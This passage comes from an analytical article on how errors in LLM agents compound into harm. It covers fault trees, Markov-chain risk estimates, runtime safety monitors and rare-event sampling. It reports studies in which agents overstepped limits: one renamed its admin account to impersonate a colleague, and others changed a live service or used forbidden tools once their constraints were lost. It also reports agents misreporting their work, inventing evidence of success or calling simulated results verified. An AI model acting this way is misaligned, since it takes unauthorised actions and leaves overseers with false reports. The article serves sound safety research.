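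The two approaches can work together. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, consider a calendar agent that can list and change events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason, without any attacker being involved. Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to identify what the people involved could lose, then turned the results into formal rules about which data may go to whom and which action must follow which. A program then searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people while following the rules. The test used a formal model of a small agent, and its guarantee depends on someone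 having correctly labelled which data are private.

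## How errors carry forward and what must coincide for harm

A path to harm can stay open for months without any agent following it. Harm usually happens when an agent's mistake goes uncorrected long enough to coincide with the other conditions the harm requires, such as a working credential and a tool that deletes things without requiring confirmation.

### Compounding errors

The simplest way to estimate how errors add up is to multiply. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.99 and t = 100 this comes to 0.37, so 63% of runs contain at least one mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task can get before the share of flawless runs drops to s:

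t = ln s / ln p.

For s = 0.5, an agent can take about 69 steps if it is 99% accurate per step, and about 693 if it is 99.9% accurate. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can therefore handle tasks about ten times as long.

These figures describe flawless runs, and most flawed runs do no harm. Suppose only one mistake in 1,000 happens where it can destroy something. In 1,000 runs of 100 steps, the agent makes at least one mistake in about 630 runs but causes harm in only about one. The formula also leaves out harm that involves no wrong step, such as the disclosure of the students' payment records.

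Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and they state that it assumes accuracy stays the same throughout the task, whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. In practice agents do correct mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but they also build on their mistakes, which makes it too optimistic.

Agents often correct their own errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,794 runs in which coding agents worked through a command line. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, nearly eight per run. It attributed each failure to one error. Agents later repaired 62% of the other 331 errors, and a further 7% made no difference, as when an agent counts four search results as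 two but never uses the number.

To test whether mistakes lead to further mistakes, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, they named one word and asked for the running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models got credit for adding correctly to a wrong total, so the drop in accuracy was not just an old error carried forward in the sum.

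Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Most agents now reason in this way, so this particular effect may matter less than it did. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which appeared in October 2026, points to a weakness that may last longer. <br>

In its tests, the model had to write down a counter and read it back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the context damaged the counter far more than the work of the step itself.

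Correcting wrong beliefs quickly greatly reduces the share of agents that hold one. Suppose agents pick up a wrong belief at 1% of steps. If they never drop it, 63% of them hold a wrong belief at step 100. If they have a 1% chance per step of dropping it, the share is 43%, and with a 20% chance it is only about 5%. The risk of harm depends more on this share than on the number of mistakes, because a dangerous action can become available at any step.

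### Wrong beliefs that last

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, and it never changed the account's name back. The damage was slight, but the case combined three familiar conditions, namely a permission broader than the task needed, an out-of-scope effect and an uncorrected false belief.

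Zhao and colleagues measured how long such errors stay hidden. In their 1,184 failed runs, the median run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error, which determined the failure, came at a median of step 7. By about step 12 the agent had passed the point of no return, after which it never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was a single step, so many agents had little time to recover.

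In one run, an agent tried to move into a folder that held a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder and discovered the problem at step 23, when a command's output showed that the agent was not in a repository. The mistake wasted work, but if the task had been to clear out the repository's old files, the same silent failure could have led the agent to delete files in another folder.

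Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of the decisive errors to agents that misused information they already had, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common cause, at 31%, was an unchecked assumption about the task or system. One agent saw a message that the program `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a shared folder where the user wanted it, and put the folder elsewhere.

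Failed runs often contain evidence against a wrong belief, but agents don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

Zhao and colleagues had both successful and failed runs, so they could check whether ignoring evidence distinguishes the two. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Task difficulty may explain some of this difference, because agents are more likely to succeed at easier tasks, where signals are also easier to understand.

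Responding to an error does not stop it from carrying forward if the agent keeps the mistaken belief. In the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, 34 agents or teams retried, changed their plan or responded in some other way, but none completely removed the error from what they were working with. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption behind the old plan. For the same reason, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

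Agents also tend to carry on after a run can no longer succeed. Only 18% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' study ended soon after the point of no return. In the rest, agents repeated what had not worked, fixed the wrong problem or ran pointless checks. In 26% of all failed runs, they invented evidence of success. This makes an error chain worse because the agent keeps acting on a false picture of the system, and its report gives people no reason to look for a problem.

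These studies cover failed tasks, not serious harm. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analyzed, no action touched a shared or outside system. They used Claude, a language model, to annotate the runs and don't report having people check its annotations. Zhao and colleagues had two people review every failed run, but they studied models from 2025. The exact timings may not apply to current agents, though both studies found the same pattern of an early assumption and a late symptom.

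### Finding the decisive step

Learning from a failed run requires finding where it went wrong. Researchers usually define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Automatic methods can often find this step in short runs but usually miss it in long ones.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to draw a graph of which steps used the results of earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and chooses the decisive one. In one example, an agent retrieves a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooks one film in the ranking, and at step 19 the team answers five instead of six. The method correctly identifies step 16 as the decisive one, since the agent had the information there but misread it.

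On Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs, this method found the exact step in 49–53% of runs, depending on the language model it used. The best earlier methods found it in 39–44%. On a newer collection, in which researchers planted the errors, the method reached 76–80%. That collection is easier in one respect, because its runs average fewer than eight steps.

Qi and colleagues' results show the effect of length most clearly, because they tested one method on seven sets of runs. The method found the exact step in 39–53% of runs in the three sets that averaged under 30 steps, and in 22–26% in the four that averaged over 50. Longer runs contain more errors to choose from, and the evidence is more spread out.

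Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that models also settle too early on a plausible explanation. They collected 50 failed runs with a median record length of 286,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the cause of each failure. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false answers on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.471. When they repeatedly told it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not read, the score rose to 0.608. Just telling it to reconsider had almost no effect.

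Other methods use more information. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint and works backwards, labelling each relevant step by its role, such as the origin of the error, a step that passed it on, or an error that the agent later fixed. On the two parts of Who&When, where it had to use the task's failure in place of a complaint, it improved on the best earlier method by 37% and 14% in relative terms.

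A diagnosis is more convincing if acting on it helps. *AgentDebug* reports 17% higher accuracy in finding the faulty step than the strongest earlier method. It also fed its diagnoses back to the agents, and task success rose by 26% in relative terms. This supports the diagnoses, but extra advice can help an agent even when it names the wrong step.

Finding the step during the run is harder. Zhao and colleagues gave a second model only the beginning of each run and asked whether it was already too late to recover. Even when given the task's requirements, the model identified at most 29% of the cases in which it was too late.

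Researchers score these methods against human labels that are themselves uncertain. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault in 88 runs from Who&When and agreed with the human label in 40. In 37 they placed the fault earlier, often because the plan already contained the false assumption that the labelled step acted on. They also found that 26 of the 58 runs in the hand-built part of Who&When ended when a content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the test program then printed a final answer that no agent had given, and the labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of them.

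Understanding how harm happens requires looking for combinations of faults, because a failure may have no single decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps may be enough to rescue a run, and that choosing the earliest is a convention. In a fault tree, if harm requires both a wrong belief and a stray credential, removing either one prevents it, so both are decisive. If two separate faults could each have caused the failure, correcting only one may not prevent it. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

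### When a lost rule meets an opportunity

Ying and colleagues tested such a combination in *The Missing Boundary*. They simulated agents doing legitimate work, such as sorting email or repairing a cloud service, and varied three factors:

- **Pressure.** The instructions add urgency, such as an approaching release deadline, without changing what the agent may do.
- **Lost constraints.** After a fixed number of turns, the harness replaces the agent's context with a summary that keeps the goal and the progress but omits the prohibitions.
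- **Opportunity.** Once the agent has taken some permitted steps, a tool appears that works but that the operator has forbidden. The agent can still finish or stop in a permitted way.

The experiments comprised 1,800 runs across 16 kinds of work and used five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M2.7. A run counted as a loss of control only if the agent made an unauthorised change that took effect.

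The main experiment tested all eight combinations of the three factors across six kinds of work. With five repetitions per model, that made 1,200 runs. The table combines the results for high and low pressure.

| Constraints in the context | Forbidden action available | Runs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | 300 | 0% |
| Complete | Yes | 300 | 9.3% |
| Lost | No | 300 | 0% |
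| Lost | Yes | 300 | 55% |

Pressure mattered less. When the constraints were gone and the forbidden action was available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%. The effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 37% to 63%, while MiniMax M2.7's fell from 87% to 80%.

Ying and colleagues then tested agents on ten new kinds of work, always with high pressure, lost constraints and an opportunity. Agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs. The rate varied by model, from 30% for Hy4 Preview to 92% for MiniMax M2.7, and by type of work, from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for rolling back a live service to an earlier version. When the researchers repeated all 250 runs with the constraints left in the context, the rate fell to 0%, although the forbidden tools still worked.

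The last experiment distinguished the effect of losing constraints from the effect of summarising itself. Across four kinds of work, agents lost control in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the constraints and in none when it kept them. In the rollback task, for instance, the operator had told the agent to prepare a plan but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a test failed. When the test failed, an agent whose summary mentioned only the goal and the available rollback changed the live service. The same model, given a summary that included the instruction, asked the release owner for permission.

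The two zeros without an opportunity follow from the design, because an agent can't make an unauthorised change if no unauthorised action will work. They don't measure how models behave. Ying and colleagues also report an interaction of 45.7 percentage points between lost constraints and opportunity, but with those two cells fixed at zero, this is the difference between 55% and 9.3%.

That large difference is the main finding. The 9.3% also matters, because those agents broke a rule they could see. The later result of 0% suggests that keeping the rules in view works well in many settings, but the earlier failures still count. The 0% is also less precise than 250 runs might suggest, because the runs cover only ten scenarios, repeated with five models.

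The 87% is a high-end figure rather than a typical rate, because it comes from the four kinds of work that had produced the most violations in the previous experiment. It reuses the runs from that experiment, and only the 100 runs with a faithful summary were new.

The environment is simulated, and every tool responds in a fixed way. More importantly, the researchers wrote the summaries to omit the rules and made the forbidden tool appear at a critical moment. The experiments therefore estimate what happens when both conditions hold, but not how often they occur together in real work.

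In the study that included the inbox experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted users' constraints into long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. The insertions were artificial, but no summarising method kept more than 29% of the constraints that people had written in real software requests. Each summary is another chance to lose a rule, and the number of summaries depends on a setting in the harness. When Salle and colleagues set the harness to summarise at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models they tested did so 15 to 28 times per run on average, compared with at most about twice at 380,000 tokens.

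Models are more likely to break a lost rule if it is specific to the company. Chen tested seven models that obeyed every rule while it was in the context. After the context was summarised, they broke company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, in 50% of cases. For general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, violations rose by only 6 percentage points, because models tend to follow these norms without being told. Company-specific rules also define the scope of most tasks.

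Chen also found that the model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek V4's. An analyst who tested the acting model only with a full context would miss this.

In a fault tree, the 55% result comes from an AND gate with two inputs, a rule missing from the context and a forbidden action that still works. The 9.3% result occurs when the rule is present, the agent disregards it and the action works. Both results require a working action, so removing that action prevents both, whereas keeping the rule in the context prevents only the first.

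### A worked example with two cut sets

The same reasoning applies to longer combinations. Suppose a company could lose its customer records for good if an agent deletes the wrong disk, and that this requires four things:

- the agent mistakes the live disk for a test copy (B);
- it can reach at least one of two credentials that allow deletion, one in a settings file (K₁) and one in an old script (K₂);
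- the hosting service deletes without confirmation (D);
- the only backups are on the same disk (V).

With + for OR and · for AND, as before, the loss L is

L = B·(K₁ + K₂)·D·V = B·K₁·D·V + B·K₂·D·V.

The two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that suffice for the harm, are {B, K₁, D, V} and {B, K₂, D, V}. The table shows which combinations remain after each of four changes.

| Change | {B, K₁, D, V} | {B, K₂, D, V} |
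|---|---|---|
| Remove the credential from the settings file | Closed | Open |
| Remove both credentials | Closed | Closed |
| Require confirmation for deletions | Closed | Closed |
| Keep backups on another system | Closed | Closed |

Removing one credential leaves a complete path through the other. Requiring confirmation closes both paths because D belongs to both sets, and the company doesn't need to know how many credentials have been left accessible to do this.

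Suppose that an agent confuses the disks in one run in 100, and that it has an independent 10% chance of finding and using each of the two credentials. The confirmation is missing and the backups are badly placed in every run until somebody changes this. The probability that the agent uses at least one credential is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the records are lost in 19 runs out of 10,000. Removing one credential reduces this to 10.

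Even that may be too optimistic, because the two credentials are only nominally independent. An agent determined to finish may keep searching until it finds a key that works, in which case removing the first key only prolongs the search.

Confirmation closes both paths only if it stops every mistaken deletion. If a supervisor wrongly approves one mistaken deletion in five, the records are still lost in about four runs out of 10,000. If the approval request only repeats the agent's own description of the disk, the supervisor may approve nearly all mistaken deletions. And if the agent can confirm the deletion itself, the extra step doesn't protect the records.

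The cut sets also leave out time. The false belief has to last until the deletion, and the credential has to be valid at that moment. A belief the agent corrects after two steps is much less dangerous than one that lasts fifty, even though both appear in the formula as B.

The PocketOS deletion seems to have met every condition in a combination like this one except the last, because Railway kept another copy at a different site.

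## Estimating the probability of reaching harm

A company that graphs an agent's possible errors can ask separately whether any path leads to harm, how likely a run is to follow one, and how much damage would result. A company can often close a path without knowing how likely it is, as PocketOS could have done by removing the stray token. Probabilities become useful when a company has more paths than it can close, or has to decide whether to run the agent at all.

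Analysts often multiply the probability of harm by the damage it would do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this in its safety score, following Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 formulation of risk. This is convenient, but very different risks can have the same product. A 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $2 million and a 1-in-20 chance of losing $20,000 both cost $1,000 per task on average, yet only the larger loss might bankrupt a small firm. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

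### The chance of ending in harm

An error graph with a probability on every move is an absorbing Markov chain. Let h(s) be the probability that a run now in state s eventually ends in harm (the probability of absorption). This probability is 1 in the harmful end states and 0 in the other end states. Everywhere else,

h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) h(s′),

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that could come next. The risk in any state is therefore the average of the risks in the states that might follow, weighted by how likely each one is.

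In the earlier example, a credential error blocked one routine task in ten (S1), one blocked agent in ten used a credential not meant for the task (S2), one in ten of those deleted a live volume (S3), and half of the deletions were permanent. Working back from the end gives

- h(S3) = 0.5
- h(S2) = 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05
- h(S1) = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005
- h(S0) = 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.0005

One task in 2,000 ends in permanent loss. The risk at intermediate steps is also useful to know. Once an agent has used the wrong credential, the risk of permanent loss is 5%, a hundred times the risk at the start.

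If the graph has loops, for example because agents retry, nobody can simply work back from the end, but the equations still have a solution. Put the probabilities of moving between states that aren't end states in a matrix Q, and the probabilities of moving from those states straight to harm in a column R. Then

h = (I − Q)⁻¹R.

The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of visits to each state before the run ends. In the example, a run visits S3 an average of 0.001 times, and half of those visits end in permanent loss. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the same textbook formula to agents, though mainly to calculate how often they succeed.

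A small risk per task adds up quickly. In 10,000 independent tasks, the company should expect about five permanent losses, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

### How far the answer can move

The four inputs are multiplied together, so errors in them multiply too. If all four are really twice as high, the result is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.008, which is 16 times as high. If all four are half as high, it falls to about 0.00003. An input like the chance that an agent uses a stray key is hard to estimate even to within a factor of two, and that accuracy on every input would still leave a 256-fold range in the result. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one loss could be anywhere from 27% to almost 100%.

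Some errors will cancel if the analyst guesses too high on one input and too low on another, but not if the errors have a common source. For example, an analyst who measured every input on short, tidy test tasks may have underestimated all of them.

The 99.3% also assumes that the tasks are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if repeated runs share a hidden condition, the usual formula overstates the chance of at least one success. The same is true for the chance of at least one harm. Suppose one company in 20 has a stray credential, and one task in 100 there ends in permanent loss, while the other 19 companies have no such losses. The average is still 0.0005 per task, but if each company runs 10,000 tasks, only about 5% of companies suffer a loss, and each of those would suffer about 100 if nobody intervened. A company would therefore learn more by searching for a stray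 credential than by refining the average.

Agents' results also vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each agent five times on each of 191 tasks in customer service and general assistance. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, even though they had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it.

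The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Order can decide the outcome in an error graph, since deleting an old volume loses the data unless the agent has already copied it. One run per task is therefore a poor basis for estimating the graph's probabilities. But the consistency score measures success, so it can't show how often the variation leads to harm.

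### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* uses a Markov chain to predict trouble while an agent is still running. Its main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The method has five steps:

1. An expert defines the unsafe state using a few yes-or-no statements, called predicates. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Three predicates give at most eight states.
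2. A program translates logged runs into sequences of these states and counts the moves. In the example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, or about 17%.
3. The program adds one to the count of every move that is physically possible, so that a move missing from the logs doesn't get a probability of zero.
4. From the resulting chain, it calculates the probability of staying safe from each state.
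5. During a live run, a monitor looks up this probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold, say 0.86 against a required 0.9, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

The warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the move that makes a violation likely. The agent can then change its plan, for example by turning off the stove before it leaves.

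The table shows results for simulated household tasks.

| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warns below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops the run below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the run below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of baseline task completion. The strict mode reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent finished only about one task in ten, so much of the reduction came from leaving tasks unfinished. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might respond to warnings differently.

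The monitor can also raise false alarms. In another test, on simulated driving with a control program that isn't a language model, it warned of a collision up to 38.66 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

Each chain was based on 30 runs. By the paper's own calculations, being 95% sure that an estimate is within 0.1 of the truth takes between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the setting and the type of guarantee. That precision could be enough to decide whether a robot's chance of staying safe is above 0.9, but it is far too coarse for the deletion example, where an error of 0.1 would be 200 times the probability being estimated.

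Adding one to every count creates a similar problem. If a state has five possible moves, one of which leads to harm, and none of its 100 logged visits led to harm, the estimated probability of harm is still 1 in 105, or about 1%. That estimate comes entirely from the added count, as it does for any event too rare to appear in the logs.

### What a few predicates leave out

In the kitchen example, a robot that left a minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state of the chain, because the time limit has not passed for either. A robot that plans to come straight back and one that has forgotten the stove are also in the same state. ProbGuard's statistical guarantees cover errors from having too few runs, but not errors from choosing the wrong predicates.

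The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *SafetyDrift*, which fitted a chain to 357 runs of 40 ordinary office and technical tasks. It classified each moment of a run into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Earlier levels improved predictions of the next one, so the current level doesn't contain all the relevant information. The chain predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time from the current level alone, 81.6% with one earlier level and 83.6% with two.

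Leaving out the type of task was a more serious problem. With all tasks pooled, an agent had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps from the "mild" level, but only 29.5% from "critical". The order is backwards because mild states were common in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in every type of task. Modeling each type of task with a separate chain put the levels in the expected order. From the mild level, the five-step risk was 85.1% in communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging.

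The labels counted a run as a violation if the agent read sensitive data and then irreversibly sent anything over the network, even if it had removed the sensitive parts first. The 100% violation rate for communication tasks may therefore be too high.

The chain also had no end state for finishing the task safely. The calculated probability of an eventual violation was therefore 1 from every state, even for debugging, where only 2 of 67 actual runs had a violation. Such a chain gives meaningful predictions only over a limited number of steps. An error graph avoids this problem by including runs that end safely.

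A monitor based on the separate chains caught 94.7% of violations in the test runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without watching the agent, would have done about as well. These tasks accounted for 180 of the 186 violations in the full set of runs and only 20 of the 171 safe runs, so the rule would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The monitor's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chains captured how agents go wrong.

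An analyst can at least test whether a chain leaves out too much. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* accepts a chain only if it reproduces how long successful runs take and if adding one more step of history does not improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The history check is essential. On 15 sets of artificial runs in which earlier steps mattered, it rejected the chain every time, while the timing check detected no problem. The method has worked on controlled data, and the paper leaves tests on raw runs from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

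Passing both checks would not prove the states are good enough for estimating harm. In the version of the deletion example where only blocked agents that have lost an instruction use the wrong credential, a chain that records just "blocked" gives every agent a 0.5% risk of permanent loss. The true risk is 1% for agents that have lost the instruction and zero for the rest.

### FRIESA-K

Some researchers want a single figure for the risk that remains after a company has put controls in place. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a formula called FRIESA-K:

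risk = F · Rᵢ · E · S · A / K.

F is how frequent the threat is, Rᵢ is how reachable the weak point is, E is how easy it is to exploit, S is how severe the final outcome is, A is how far the effects spread on the way to that outcome, and K is how effective the controls are.

Risk scores often rely on an expert's judgement for K. Karim and colleagues instead calculate it from a Markov model in which the system moves between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. K is the probability of catastrophe within a set time without the controls, divided by that probability with them. If a confirmation step stopped four out of five mistaken deletions in the worked example, the probability of permanent loss would fall from 0.0005 to 0.0001, and K would be 5.

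A ratio like K is less sensitive to estimation errors than the probabilities behind it. If credential errors are twice as common as the analyst thought, both probabilities double and K is still 5. That makes K useful for comparing controls on the same path. But K would also be 5 for a control that cut the risk from 50% to 10%, so the analyst needs the rest of the formula to judge whether a path deserves attention.

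Those other factors are the weak part. Karim and colleagues score two cases, a warehouse robot at 2,563,283 and an agent that processes loan documents at 966,412. The scores don't measure dollars or injuries, and Karim and colleagues say they are uncalibrated and suitable only for comparison. Even the comparison mostly reflects the default values for severity and spread, which by themselves would make the robot's score 2.64 times the loan agent's. The actual ratio is 2.65.

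The rates in the Markov model are also default values, not measurements. They imply that the robot has a 50.6% chance of catastrophe within three quarters of a second, even with its controls. No warehouse would run such a robot, so the case is best read as a demonstration of the arithmetic. Karim and colleagues simulated each case 5,000 times using the same assumed values, so the simulations don't test whether those values are realistic. Calibrating the model would require records of how often real systems enter each state, how often controls return them to safety and how large the losses from failures are.

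Karim and colleagues assume an attacker, so applying the formula to benign errors would mean redefining F as the frequency of ordinary trouble, such as blocked tasks, and E as the agent's tendency to take the harmful step. They also treat the factors in the numerator as independent, although an agent under pressure may both run into more trouble and handle it worse.

### Harm too rare to see in tests

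Suppose a company tests an agent in 1,000 runs and sees no harm. If the true rate of harm per run is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is six times the 0.05% rate in the deletion example. At that lower rate, 1,000 runs would produce no permanent loss 61% of the time.

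Adding more runs improves the estimate slowly. Lowering the bound to 0.05% takes about 6,000 runs without harm. If the true probability is 0.05%, observing 100 losses, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate, takes about 200,000 runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that an event with a probability of around 1 in 100,000 may need on the order of a million samples. Each of those samples is a single response, and a long agent run takes far more compute.

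A small test can miss harmful outputs that appear when a model is run many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. These requests were deliberate misuse, but a small test can miss rare mistakes for the same statistical reason.

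Subset simulation, which Au and Beck published in 2001 for engineering failures, gets further with fewer samples by splitting a rare event into several more common ones. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Each factor is the chance of reaching one level from the level before, and can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample.

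Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses, which waste money. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest responses. The shortest of these responses set a threshold that a random prompt has about a 0.1 probability of passing. They then made small random changes to the 100 prompts, rejecting any change that made the response shorter than the threshold, until they had a new set of 1,000. They repeated the process with higher thresholds until they reached the target length.

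For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and the target was 6,000. About a tenth of the prompts at each stage passed the threshold, and about 23% of the last set reached the target. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.233 = 0.000233, or one prompt in 4,300. It took 3,700 evaluations. Ordinary sampling with the same number of evaluations would have found less than one case on average.

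In four tests on other models, the average estimates agreed with direct sampling. But the prompts were strings of random tokens, unlike anything a user would type, and changing how the program generated them shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in real use.

An analyst could apply the same idea to agents by using the states in an error graph as the levels. In the deletion example, 1,000 runs would produce about 100 blocked agents. The analyst would save a copy of each blocked agent's context and system, then start 1,000 new runs from these copies. The agent would use the wrong credential in about 100 of the new runs, and the analyst would save those and start 1,000 more from them. The 3,000 runs would yield about 100 mistaken deletions, compared with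 about three in 3,000 ordinary runs.

Unlike a fitted Markov chain, this method doesn't require the analyst to reduce the agent's history to predicates, because every new run starts from a full copy. However, runs that start from the same few copies will resemble each other, so 100 deletions obtained this way are weaker evidence than 100 independent ones. The analyst also has to know the levels in advance, and an agent that deletes the wrong volume without ever being blocked would not appear in the count. *SCARCE* (2026) similarly objects that subset simulation needs a measure of how close each sample is to failure.

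Another option is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, then fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries to predict that probability for the worst query in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the deletion example, an error of that size could put the forecast anywhere from one permanent loss in 20,000 tasks to one in 200. The method also assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of queries as the test set, and Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

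Real usage data can make the test conditions more representative. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations and fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from its actual use. AlgeriaTech News reports that the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The method would be sensitive enough to detect an event as common as the one in the deletion example if a single response could cause it. But an error chain takes many steps, and each action changes what the agent sees next, so a test would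 also have to reproduce the systems around the agent.

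## Repeated attempts, stopping and the limits of test data

An evaluation usually gives an agent a fixed number of steps and reports the share of runs that went wrong. Ying and colleagues' agents lost control in 55% of runs, but that figure applies to the turn limit in their experiment. An operator who wants to let an agent work ten times as long can't calculate the new rate from the old one alone, because it also depends on how many runs were still going at the limit and so would have had more chances to do harm.

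### Completion, stopping and escape

Bouke models a run as a series of attempts, up to a limit K. An attempt can be a tool call, a turn or something else, as long as the unit stays the same. At each attempt, one of four things happens:

- The agent completes the task within its scope.
- The agent stops safely, by declaring the task infeasible or asking a person for help, and does nothing more.
- An action has an effect outside the scope, which Bouke calls an escape.
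- The run continues. This includes cases where the agent tries something out of scope and the environment blocks it.

Completion, safe stopping and escape are "competing hazards", because a run that ends in one of these ways can't end in another. Let s, g and e be their probabilities at a given attempt, if the run has not ended before it, and let h = s + g + e. To escape at attempt t, a run must first get through t − 1 attempts without ending. The probability of an escape within K attempts is therefore

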